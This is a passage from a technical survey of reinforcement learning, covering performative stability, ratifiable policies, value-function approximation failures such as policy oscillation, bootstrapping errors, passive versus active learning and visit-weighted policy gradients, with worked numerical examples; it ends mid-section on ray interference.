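The same problem arises in machine learning whenever a model's outputs affect the data used to train its next version. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a stable model's data do not refute its optimality, even if a better model exists.

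*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst of all those available. For example, suppose a shop chooses a level of promotion θ between 0 and 1. Promotion costs θ²/2 and brings in θ times the public's interest, which settles at 0.8θ. Full promotion earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. But if interest stayed at 0.8, a promotion level of 0.8 would earn slightly more, 0.32. The shop therefore cuts promotion to 0.8, interest falls to 0.64, and profit falls to 0.19. The best level for the new data is 0.64, and if the shop keeps choosing the best level for its latest data, promotion and profit both fall towards zero.

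If interest had settled at 0.4θ, zero promotion really would have been best. This fits a more reassuring result in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the framework. If the loss curves steeply enough around its minimum and predictions influence the data only weakly, all stable and optimal models lie close together.

A single stable model may not exist. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall a case in which the outcome is 0 after any prediction above 1/2 and 1 after any other, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They propose choosing at random among the models that a learning algorithm has produced over time. In this case, a mixture of predictions just above and just below 1/2 is nearly stable because the outcomes average 1/2. They proved that such mixtures become stable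 however the data depend on the model's predictions, as long as the algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

This guarantee weakens for policies that make several decisions in a row. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two tests of a policy. The local test weights possible improvements in each state by how often the current policy visits it, while the global test compares the policy with every alternative. When q is 0.1, always staying passes the local test exactly, because the policy never visits the second state and so gives it no weight. It fails the global test by 2 points, the difference between 3 and 1. Mandal proved that learning can always produce a mixture that comes as close as desired to passing the local test, but that in some environments no mixture comes close to passing the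 global one.

One of Mandal's examples shows why improving one decision at a time may not help. A player must survive a chain of stages, each with two possible actions. An opponent decides at random, once for the whole attempt, which action is safe. Suppose there are ten stages and the other action is fatal half the time. A player that picks at random at each stage survives 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, of attempts. Changing its choice at one stage gains nothing on average, because both actions are equally likely to be safe. But choosing the same action at every stage would raise survival to about 50 per cent.

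When the environment's transitions vary little with the policy, Mandal's second algorithm comes close to passing the global test. It updates every state equally, however rarely the policy visits it, so in the stay/go example q would rise at full speed whatever the value of p. These updates require samples from states the policy might never reach by itself. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim directly for the optimum by trying slightly altered policies and measuring the reward each earns in the environment it creates. Their guarantee also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency, which excludes cases where the policy almost never visits a state.

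### Policies that are best only if expected

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate the value of each action while the environment responds to their policy. One example is a self-driving car that always drives cautiously. Once other drivers know this, they cut in more often, so caution earns less reward than it did in tests where nobody knew how the car would behave.

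A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is a best action, given that the learner follows that policy. Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the learner increasingly takes the action with the highest estimated value and that its estimates become accurate.

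A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a player takes either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a smaller sum. A predictor who knows the player's policy has filled the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the open one. In Bell and colleagues' version, a player that takes only the closed box with probability x expects 10x from taking it alone and 10x + 5 from taking both. Taking both looks better by 5 whatever x is, so a learner that compares the two actions moves towards always taking both, which earns 5. Always taking only the closed box would earn 10, but that policy isn't ratifiable.

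Sometimes a good policy and a bad one are both ratifiable. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent who draws actions from the same policy. Both get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they differ. If the learner always plays B, it correctly predicts a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A. Testing would correct the robot's mistake about the footbridge, but here occasional tests of A still favour B. If the learner tries A at random a fraction ε of the time, so does the opponent, and on average A earns 2ε while B earns 1 − ε. A looks better only if more than a third of all moves are A.

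In the stay/go example, by contrast, continued practice helps. Staying with q at 0.1 is ratifiable in the first state but not in the second, where the learner mostly takes an action worth 0 although another is worth 3. A learner that meets the theorem's conditions and keeps visiting both states can't settle on this policy. If it stops exploring, it only has to meet the weaker condition that the actions it still takes are equally good. Like the self-confirming equilibrium described earlier, this condition doesn't test untried actions, and any deterministic policy satisfies it.

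The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle. Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose its actions with the same probabilities as the learner, scoring 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. Learners that nearly always took the action with the highest estimate kept switching among the three actions, staying with each for longer and longer periods. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these results as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. In Newcomb's problem, that means comparing 10 with 5, which gives the right answer, but a task with many states has far more policies than actions.

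### An error that self-generated data removes

The stay/go learner correctly predicts its own later mistakes. A learner can also predict mistakes that it wouldn't make, and training on its own behaviour corrects those predictions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*. It arises when a model learns to predict other players' moves and then chooses the moves that a player who went on to win would probably have made.

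In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. These players win only one time in four after a first diamond, so only a third of the winners began with one. A model that imitates the winners therefore opens with a heart two times in three. But the model would always win after a first diamond, unlike the random players, because every winner who began that way chose two more diamonds.

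Retraining the model on its own winning games helps, whereas more data from the same players would not. Each round doubles the odds of an opening diamond relative to a heart, so the diamond's probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and the chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 3/4, then 5/6, then 9/10. Douglas and colleagues proved that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite task with a fixed number of steps and a win-or-lose result at the end, provided the initial policy gives every action some probability.

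They also tested retraining on noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on all 255,168 possible games, and had it play as a winner would against random opponents. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 0.71 when moving first, and 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. In theory, incoherence is guaranteed to decline only in the limit, so the experiment is clearer evidence that retraining improves play than it is for the proposed reason.

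The same procedure would also teach the stay/go learner to go, if its payoffs of 1, 3 and 0 were replaced by success probabilities of 1/3, 1 and 0. Starting from p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, q jumps to 1 after one round, because no successful episode contains the wrong action. The probability of going, p, drops to 0.23 in that round because few early trips succeeded, then rises to 0.47, 0.73 and 0.89 over the next three. But these figures assume exact probabilities rather than a finite sample of episodes. If p starts at 0.01 and q is still 0.1, the learner goes and succeeds in an average of one episode in 1,000, so a batch of 500 has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such success. A model that copied the successes in such a batch exactly would never go again.

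## Approximate value functions that favour the wrong policy

The stay/go learner had a separate probability for each of its two decisions. With function approximation, states share parameters, so improving the prediction for one state can worsen the prediction for another. A learner can therefore correctly predict everything that happens to it and still choose the worse of two policies, because the choice also depends on its predictions for states it doesn't visit.

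### Approximate policy iteration

*Approximate policy iteration* repeats two steps. The evaluation step estimates the value function of the current policy, again weighting each state's squared error by how often the policy visits it. The improvement step then creates a greedy policy, which takes the action in each state with the highest sum of immediate reward and predicted value of the next state. The next evaluation step uses this new policy.

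As Bertsekas warned, the improvement step may rely on predictions for states that the policy rarely visits. If the learner stored its predictions in a table, its prediction for a state it never visits would not change, like the robot's prediction of 4 for the footbridge. With shared parameters, the prediction changes whenever the learner fits other states, and it can reach almost any value.

### Three examples with five states

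Young and Sutton illustrate this with three small tasks. In each, the learner starts in state A and goes either left through B and D or right through C and E, after which the episode ends. Its only choice is at A, and neither move from A gives a reward. In all three tasks, going right gives a total reward of 2 and going left gives 0. The learner stores one value estimate for A, one shared by B and E, and one shared by C and D.

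Let ρ be the probability that the policy goes right. It visits C and E in a fraction ρ of episodes, and B and D in the rest. The best-fitting shared number is the average of the two true values, weighted by these frequencies:

v̂(B) = v̂(E) = (1 − ρ) v(B) + ρ v(E)

v̂(C) = v̂(D) = ρ v(C) + (1 − ρ) v(D)

At A, the greedy policy goes left if v̂(B) is higher and right if v̂(C) is higher. The tasks differ only in when the rewards arrive along each route, which changes the true values of D and E.

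| Example | True values of B, C, D, E | Predicted value of left, v̂(B) | Predicted value of right, v̂(C) | Greedy choice at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 3ρ | 1 + ρ | Left if ρ is above 1/2, right if below |
| Two outcomes | 0, 2, −1, −1 | −ρ | 3ρ − 1 | Right if ρ is above 1/4, left otherwise |
| Worst case | 0, 2, −1, 3 | 3ρ | 3ρ − 1 | Always left |

In the switching example, suppose the policy at first always goes right. It visits C and E, which are worth 2 and 3, and the two shared numbers match these values exactly. But B has the same number as E, so going left appears to be worth 3, and the greedy policy switches to left. It then visits B and D, which are worth 0 and 1, and the shared numbers match these values exactly. Because C has the same number as D, going right appears to be worth 1, more than the 0 for going left, so the policy switches back. This repeats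 forever, and the learner earns 1 per episode on average instead of 2. Researchers call this *policy oscillation*.

In the two-outcome example, the result depends on the starting policy. If ρ starts at 0.3, the predictions are −0.3 for left and −0.1 for right, so the learner goes right from then on. If ρ starts at 0.2, the predictions are −0.2 and −0.4, so the learner goes left from then on. It then predicts −1 for C, although its true value is 2. Trying right a few times would not correct this, because it would barely change the average that C shares with D. The learner would have to go right in more than a quarter of its episodes before it came to prefer right.

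In the worst-case example, the learner ends up going left whichever policy it starts with. If it always goes right, it correctly predicts 2 for C and 3 for E, but B also appears to be worth 3, so it switches to left. If it always goes left, it correctly predicts 0 for B and −1 for D, but C also appears to be worth −1, so it keeps going left. Exploration doesn't help, because going left looks better by exactly 1 whatever ρ is. Even if the learner went right in 99 episodes out of 100, the next improvement step would still send it left.

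The learner's three numbers are enough to represent the better policy, because any setting with v̂(C) above v̂(B) makes the greedy policy go right. The evaluation step can also fit the visited states perfectly under either fixed choice. The result depends on how the fit weights its errors. Suppose the learner took each route equally often and gave B and C, the states it compares at A, three times the weight of D and E. In the worst-case example, v̂(B) would be (3 × 0 + 3)/4 = 0.75 and v̂(C) would be (3 × 2 − 1)/4 = 1.25, so the learner would go right.

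A learner can also avoid the problem by using Monte Carlo policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly to raise its actual returns. In these tasks, the average return is 2ρ, so the learner always moves towards going right. Young and Sutton therefore exempt this method from their criticism. But single returns are noisy, and one reason to keep using value functions is that they make the estimates steadier. Policy gradients can also be very slow, as in the stay/go example.

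### Gradual updates, bootstrapping and neural networks

Approximate policy iteration as described here fits each policy completely before changing it, and it learns from full returns instead of bootstrapped targets. The failures don't depend on either feature. Young and Sutton proved that *approximate value iteration*, which uses bootstrapped targets, has the same fixed points in these examples. There are none in the switching example, two in the two-outcome example, and only the worse policy in the worst case. Their proof covers any task where predictions are linear in the parameters and each deterministic policy has exactly one parameter setting that fits all the visited states perfectly.

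They also ran three learning algorithms 30 times on each example. One was Q-learning with 5 per cent random actions. The other two were *actor-critic* methods, which adjust a policy gradually using the predictions of a value function trained alongside it. One actor-critic method learned its values from full returns and the other from bootstrapped targets.

In the switching example, Q-learning oscillated, while both actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of left and right. At ρ = 1/2, both routes have a predicted value of 1.5, so the predictions give no reason to change the policy, although it earns only 1 on average. In the two-outcome example, runs of all three algorithms ended at one or other of the two stable policies, except for some runs with a bootstrapped critic that appeared to reach neither. In the worst-case example, all three consistently learned to go left. Q-learning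 at first tended towards the better policy, then moved away from it as its predictions became more accurate for the states it visited.

Young and Sutton then tested small neural networks. Each state had its own range of inputs on a line, so no two states looked the same. But they ordered the ranges so that a network with only two hidden units had to treat B like E to fit the right-hand route, and C like D to fit the left-hand one. They trained each network as a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer, and had it take random actions 10 per cent of the time.

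With four hidden units, the networks learned good policies in all three examples, though very slowly in the worst-case example. With two hidden units, they kept oscillating in the switching example. In the two-outcome example, many runs first moved towards the worse policy, but all 30 eventually found the better one. Young and Sutton could not say whether this was typical of DQN or specific to their set-up. In the worst-case example, most runs ended up favouring the worse policy, while seven of the 30 kept switching.

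The four-unit results suggest that a large enough network can avoid the problem, but Young and Sutton argue that common benchmarks make this look easier than it is. An Atari 2600 game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the networks that play it can have more than a million parameters, which take up over 4,000 kilobytes. A learner in a much more complicated world could not represent every state accurately. In practice, even a large network never fits its data completely, so its errors still depend on which states the learner visits.

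### Oscillation and churn

Gordon observed policy oscillation in 1996 in Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that predicts the value of the policy it follows. Bertsekas later described it as a general property of methods that combine on-policy evaluation with greedy improvement, but it was unclear how bad the resulting policies could be. Young and Sutton then showed that the same mechanism can lead to the worst available policy, even when learning converges.

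Policies based on deep networks can also change quickly, though not necessarily in cycles. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a typical DQN playing Atari games, a handful of updates changes the greedy action in a large fraction of states. Schaul and colleagues consider high-variance updates to deep networks the most likely cause. They also suggest that this churn may be useful, because a learner whose greedy action keeps changing tries many actions without deliberately exploring.

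*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes churn, in which training a network on a small batch of experience also changes its outputs for states outside the batch. Churn in the value function and churn in the policy can reinforce each other, because the changed values alter the policy, and the altered policy changes what the value function has to predict.

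One response is to move only part of the way towards the greedy policy at each step. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) derives a step size that grows with the estimated advantage of the greedy policy and shrinks as that policy differs more from the current one. In the switching example, small steps can let the policy settle near ρ = 1/2. Small steps alone cannot prevent failure in the worst-case example, because every step goes in the wrong direction.

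### How bootstrapping can defeat corrective feedback

The learner could correct its overestimates of option B because each trial revealed an actual payoff. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) argue in *DisCor* that bootstrapping can prevent this corrective feedback. Suppose state X always leads to state Y without a reward, and the learner predicts a value of 5 for Y when its true value is 1. With a discount factor of 1, the target for X is also 5. More visits to X move its prediction towards 5, even though its true value is 1. The learner can't correct its prediction for X until it has corrected its prediction for Y.

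Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that has a root, two states below it, and four leaves below those. In each state, the learner chooses the left or right branch, and the rewards come at the leaves. Only the leaves have targets made up entirely of actual rewards, but the learner visits each leaf less often than the states above it. A policy that picks branches at random visits the root in every episode, each middle state in half of them, and each leaf in a quarter. If states share parameters, the many updates near the root, which use unreliable targets, also disturb the predictions for the leaves.

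A simplified version shows how much this can slow learning. Suppose one leaf gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, the discount factor is 1 and all predictions start at 0. The root and the rewarding leaf share a single predicted value, w, and every other state has its own. The correct value for both is 1, so w can represent both exactly. But a learner that picks branches at random visits the root four times as often as that leaf, so each fit sets w to 0.8 times the root's target plus 0.2 times the leaf's reward of 1.

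The root's target is the current prediction for the middle state on the way to the rewarded leaf, and that state's target is the current w. Over successive fits, w goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.488, and it comes within 1 per cent of 1 after 41 fits. If the learner fitted the leaf first and then the middle state, two fits would be enough. In a tree with ten levels, a random policy reaches the rewarded leaf once in 512 episodes, and the same calculation gives about 21,000 fits, compared with nine when working back from the leaf. A greedy learner would do better, because it would head for the rewarded leaf once its predictions there rose above zero.

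Kumar and colleagues derive a general lower bound for a family of such trees with H levels. If Q-learning on its own data converges at all, it needs at least on the order of γ^(−H) fits, whether the data come from the latest policy or from a replay buffer of all its policies. The bound assumes that only one action at one leaf gives a reward, that predictions are linear in nearly independent features, and that the parameters start near zero. It also assumes that the learner trains on every possible transition and that its policy affects only their weights, so a failure to explore doesn't cause the delay.

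With γ at 0.99, γ^(−H) is about 23,000 for 1,000 levels but less than 3 for 100. The bound is therefore informative only when episodes are much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kumar and colleagues give a figure of about a billion for 1,000 levels, but that also includes a factor for a policy that takes every action at least 1 per cent of the time. By their analysis, fitting states in order of target reliability would need only a number of fits polynomial in H.

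They also looked for the problem in grid worlds small enough that they could compute the true values. They again supplied every transition, varied only the weights on them, and measured how the change in each state's error correlated with how often the policy visited it. When the network trained on true values, more visits were associated with falling errors until learning finished after about 25 rounds. When it trained on bootstrapped targets, more visits were associated with rising errors for long periods.

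In the same kind of test, a learner trained on the latest policy's data sometimes settled on poor predictions even though its network could represent better ones. A replay buffer made this less common, but an almost optimal policy could still get worse. Learning was especially unstable when rewards were sparse.

### DisCor

Kumar and colleagues propose giving less weight to experience with unreliable targets. Their method, DisCor (short for distribution correction), trains a second network to estimate the accumulated error Δ of each prediction:

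Δ(s, a) = |Q(s, a) − target| + γ Δ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the learner would take in the next state s′. Each transition in the replay buffer then gets a weight proportional to exp(−γ Δ(s′, a′)/τ), where Δ is the estimated error of the next prediction and the temperature τ controls how sharply the weight falls as Δ rises. If γ is 0.99 and Δ rises by τ, the weight falls to about 37 per cent of its previous value. Transitions at the end of an episode don't depend on a later prediction, so they keep their full weight, and learning tends to proceed backwards from those transitions.

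This differs from prioritised experience replay, a common method that trains most often on transitions where the prediction and target disagree most. If the target is wrong, a large disagreement is a poor reason to train on that transition. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, prioritised replay did poorly with sparse rewards and on robotic manipulation.

On a benchmark in which one network learns ten simulated manipulation tasks together, DisCor's success rate was 50 per cent higher than that of soft actor-critic, the standard method it modifies. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven tasks and soft actor-critic on three. On the Atari game Pong, DisCor and a DQN with three-step targets both scored 17. On Breakout, DisCor scored 175 and the DQN scored 37, but three-step targets hurt DQN in this game, so a plain DQN would be a fairer comparison.

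DisCor performed about the same as soft actor-critic on three standard locomotion tasks, which existing methods already handled well. It did better than soft actor-critic when Kumar and colleagues added noise to the rewards. These tests used only three or four runs per task with DisCor. DisCor's error estimates were also bootstrapped, and like any reweighting method, it can't supply missing experience.

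### Errors that add up over long tasks

More recently, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found that bootstrapped errors remain a problem even when the data cover a task well. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, they trained learners on up to a billion recorded transitions from simulated robots, a thousand times as many as in typical data sets for learning without interaction. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the hardest, moving eight cubes. Enlarging a network 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but not enough to master them.

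To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues used a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared a DQN that bootstrapped after every step with one that added up 64 actual rewards before using a prediction. As they lengthened the chain from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version deteriorated faster. Unvisited states can't explain the difference, because the data covered the whole chain evenly.

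*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains how small prediction errors accumulate. A residual is the gap between a prediction and its one-step target. If a fixed policy moves along a chain whose final value is known, the error in the first prediction equals the sum of the residuals along the chain. A hundred residuals of 0.1 in the same direction make an error of 10. If their signs vary independently, the typical error is 0.1 × √100 = 1. The prediction at the start of a task can therefore have a large error even when the training loss looks small at every step.

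Xu and colleagues assume that residuals behave like random noise with only weak correlations, and estimate that the typical prediction error for a given training loss then grows with the square root of the number of steps. Kumar and colleagues' bound grows exponentially, but it applies to a different quantity, the number of updates that learning needs in a specially constructed tree.

Longer targets reduce the number of residuals in the sum, but they also include the rewards of actions that the learner would no longer take. If those actions were poor, the targets are too low, and more data won't remove the bias. Xu and colleagues extend a target through a recorded action only if the value network gives that action a value at least as high as the best of several sampled alternatives. On long robotic tasks, this method did better than one-step targets or targets of a fixed length, although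 most of the targets it used were one or a few steps long.

Bootstrapping can also inflate predictions when neighbouring states look alike. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes this happening when a learner receives a reward and the state hardly changes. Raising the prediction for the rewarded action also raises it in the next state. That action then has the highest prediction there, so the target rises again. If the network gave both states the same prediction, repeated training on a reward of 1 with γ = 0.99 would raise that prediction towards a limit of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even if the learner received the reward only once.

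However, bootstrapping can't fully explain unstable learning. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) reports tests on a balancing task where the targets came from simulating the policy with the task's real dynamics instead of from earlier predictions. This made learning much more reliable, but good policies still turned bad with further training. On average, only 28 per cent of the 100 training rounds produced a successful policy.

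### Learning from another learner's data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested whether bootstrapped learners, which can fail on their own data, do better with data that their mistakes don't influence. They paired an active learner with a passive one, modelling the set-up on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

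In the reinforcement learning version, both learners are DQNs with the same architecture and different random starting parameters. The active network plays an Atari game and fills a replay buffer. Both networks train on the same batches from this buffer in the same order, but the passive network's decisions never affect the data. Each network also plays separate evaluation games. Ostrovski and colleagues ran the experiment on 57 games for 200 million steps each.

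The passive network generally played much worse, although the active network had learned to play well from exactly the same data. The two networks made similar predictions for the actions that the active network usually took, but their predictions for other actions agreed less. After 100 million steps, they ranked different actions highest in more than 75 per cent of states on average. The passive network lacks corrective feedback because the data contain little evidence against its overestimates of actions that the active network avoids.

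Bootstrapping worsened the passive network's errors but did not cause most of the performance gap between it and the active network. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some actions, and the overestimates grew during training. Ostrovski and colleagues then trained it on targets computed entirely by the active network. In the four games they examined most closely, this removed the excess overestimation, but the passive network still learned effectively only in the easiest game.

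They also tested whether a network that already plays well can keep its skill. They trained a DQN normally, copied it, and froze the original. The copy then trained on games played by the frozen original, whose policy was the one the copy started with. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When they instead trained the copy on the last replay buffer, which contained games by many earlier versions of the network, the decline was similar but slower.

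Replacing Q-learning with simple regression on the returns that followed each action didn't stop the decline. This method doesn't bootstrap or take a maximum over predictions, and the data came from the policy whose value it estimated. The average prediction error on those data fell while the quality of play collapsed. An appendix to *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a freshly initialised network trained the same way also learned to predict returns accurately, but never played better than chance.

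As in the five-state examples, evaluation improves different predictions from those the greedy step relies on. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that successful greedy improvement from an approximate evaluation looks implausible in this setting, even with on-policy data. They argue that the training data need to overlap with the behaviour of the policy that the greedy step produces, which the learner can't know beforehand.

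Several further tests support their view that gaps in the data and the network's faulty generalisation across those gaps are the main causes:

- The passive network did better relative to its twin when the active one took more random actions.
- Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse, so it had not simply trained too little.
- A passive network that trained only its last layer, and took the other four from its twin, performed about as well as the active one.

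The passive network also needed only a moderate amount of its own experience to recover. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of each training batch came from its own games, and disappeared when half did.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something else constrains the learner. Earlier work had trained strong Atari players on fixed data, but it used all 200 million transitions of a training run, whereas the passive learner drew on only the latest million. Increasing that window to four million mostly delayed the decline. The experiments therefore don't show that learning would fail with a sufficiently large and varied data set, or with methods designed to stay close to their data.

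The results are also compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding that acting on an error doesn't always correct it. Their tests gave the learner every transition, but learning still failed when training put more weight on states with bad targets. The passive networks had too little data about the actions they would take. Self-generated experience can supply that data, but it doesn't ensure that the targets are reliable.

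### Passive learning with a model of the environment

A learner might avoid some of these problems by learning a model of how its environment works (a *world model*) and training its policy on imagined experience, instead of learning values directly from recorded actions. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested this approach using DreamerV3 on 31 tasks, including simulated locomotion, manipulation and simple games. They compared active learners with passive ones that trained on the same experience, either in its original order or with all of it available from the start.

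The passive learners again generally did worse. Their policies exploited errors in the world model and led them into states that the data barely covered. The model predicted badly in those states, and mistakes compounded as they did for the network that learned to drive from recordings. In a maze, neither passive learner reached the goal. The active learner's final route passed through cells with a median of 650 visits in the data. The median was 54.5 for the passive learner that had all the data from the start, and 37 for the one that received the data in the original order.

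Chen and colleagues gave some passive learners the active learner's own world model, but they still performed worse than the active learner, by a little in some tasks and a lot in others. Passive learners trained only on the second half of the active learner's data, collected when it was most skilled, did worse than those trained on all of it, because skilled play covered fewer situations. Adding data from deliberate exploration helped.

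As in the Atari experiments, a small amount of self-generated data made a large difference, with about 10 per cent restoring performance to roughly the level of the active learner. Chen and colleagues then let the passive learner collect more data only when its world model did much worse on its own test episodes than on the stored data. This achieved similar results with an average of 5.67 per cent self-generated data, not counting the test episodes, which also require access to the environment. The benefit varied by task. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, self-generated data added nothing because the passive learner already did well and sometimes learned faster than the active one.

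## How rarely visited states stop being learned

Monte Carlo policy gradient found the better route in the five-state examples, but it still trains on the learner's own data. It improves the policy in each state at a rate proportional to how often the learner visits it. A learner that acts badly in a rarely visited state can therefore take millions of steps to improve, and sometimes it never does.

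### How visits weight the policy gradient

The *policy gradient* is the list of slopes of the expected return J with respect to the policy's parameters. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, π(a|s) the probability that it takes action a there, and Q_π(s, a) the value of taking a and then following π. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is

∇J = Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q_π(s, a)

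The inner sum measures how much the learner could gain by changing its action probabilities in one state, and the formula multiplies that gain by the state's share of visits. These shares don't have to be calculated. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a learner that follows its policy meets the states in the right proportions, so a plain average over its experience gives the weighted sum. In the stay/go example, the slope for q was 3p, where 3 was the gain from choosing the right action and p was how often the learner visited the state.

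Many policies use a *softmax*, which gives each action in each state a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The slope for a single score is then proportional to

d_π(s) · π(a|s) · A_π(s, a)

where the *advantage* A_π is the amount by which the action's value exceeds the average value of acting in that state under π. An action with a large advantage still gains very slowly if the learner rarely visits the state or rarely takes the action there.

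This weighting correctly reflects how much reward a small change to the current policy would gain, since better behaviour in a state the learner never enters adds no reward. But the best policy may spend most of its time in states that the current policy rarely visits.

### A corridor with the goal at the far end

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a corridor of n states with a goal at the right end. In each state, two actions lead left and one leads right. The learner starts at the left end, where the left actions have no effect, and at first chooses all actions with equal probability.

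Getting from the first state to the second takes three steps on average. From any later state, the learner makes an average of two moves left before it moves right, and after each one it has to cover the previous stretch again. Each stretch therefore takes twice as long as the one before, plus three steps. The averages are 3, 9, 21 and so on, and over the whole corridor they add up to

3(2ⁿ − n − 1)

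For 50 states, this is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ steps, which would take more than a century at a million steps a second. A learner that always moved right would need 49 steps.

Until the learner reaches the goal, every return is zero, and so is any sensible estimate of the gradient. The true gradient is tiny, so this estimate is close to it. If the true slopes for two parameters are 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and −4 × 10⁻¹⁰, an estimate of zero for both is off by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the learner can't use it to decide which parameter to raise and which to lower. An estimate with a random error of 0.001 is no more useful, because the noise determines its direction.

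*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) derives a bound on the number of samples needed to estimate each slope to within ε. The bound grows in proportion to 1/ε². To find the gradient's direction, ε has to be smaller than the gradient itself, so a gradient of about 10⁻⁷ requires roughly 10¹⁴ samples. A policy's *mixing time* is roughly how long it takes before the learner's position no longer depends on where it started. Earlier analyses stressed this quantity, but Kakade argues that it is a distraction, since the random policy in the corridor mixes quickly and its gradient is still useless.

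The learner in the corridor isn't permanently stuck, because a random policy reaches the goal eventually.

### A plateau with two states

Kakade and Langford's other example has only two states, i and j, and the learner visits both from the beginning. In each state it can stay or cross to the other. Staying earns a reward of 1 at i and 2 at j, and crossing earns nothing, so the best policy is to go to j and stay there, for an average reward of 2. At first, the learner stays with probability 0.8 at i and 0.1 at j.

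| | State i | State j |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Share of time | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Value of staying minus value of crossing | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| Slope of the average reward for the probability of staying | 1.26 | 0.26 |

Staying is better than crossing by almost the same amount in both states, i and j. But the learner spends about 4.5 times as long at i, so the slope there is nearly five times as steep, and it learns to stay at i sooner than at j. Staying at i reduces its visits to j, which slows its learning there even more.

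The learner keeps reinforcing the wrong habit until it stays at j long enough to make a visit worthwhile. A visit takes two unrewarded steps, one to cross over and one to return, while each step of staying at j earns 2. This beats the steady 1 per step at i only if the learner stays at j for more than two steps on average. For that, the probability of staying at j, which starts at 0.1, must exceed 2/3.

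Kakade and Langford followed the exact gradient in very small steps, using a softmax policy. The share of time at j fell from 0.2 to about 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stayed at about 1 for on the order of 10⁷ time units. Kakade reports in *A Natural Policy Gradient* that the learner eventually reached the optimal policy, so with exact gradients learning was extremely slow but did not fail permanently. A learner estimating the gradient from experience would be worse off, because at the lowest point it would spend only about one step in ten million at j.

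Kakade's remedy, the *natural policy gradient*, rescales the update by a measure of how much each parameter changes the policy's action probabilities. If every action in every state has its own score, the rescaling cancels both d_π(s) and π(a|s), and each score changes in proportion to that action's advantage alone. In the two-state problem, the natural gradient reached the optimal policy about 10⁷ times faster, although the ordinary gradient raised the average reward faster at the start. The natural gradient also improved quickly on Tetris, where the ordinary gradient did very poorly, though the ordinary gradient eventually caught up in a smaller version of the game.

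The natural gradient makes the learner respond more strongly to the data it has about a rare state, but it doesn't provide new data. The learner still has to visit state j to learn that staying there is better.

### When learning one thing suppresses another

An action can also become too rare to learn in a state that the learner visits often. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, show how this happens when a policy shares parameters. (They named the effect after a plot of the learning paths that looks a little like a ray, the fish.)

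In their smallest example, a learner faces one of two contexts at random and chooses one of two actions. Action 1 pays 1 in context 1, action 2 pays 1 in context 2, and the wrong action pays nothing. The policy has one parameter for each context, θ₁ and θ₂, and a shared parameter θ₃ that favours action 1 in both. The probabilities of acting rightly in the two contexts are

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

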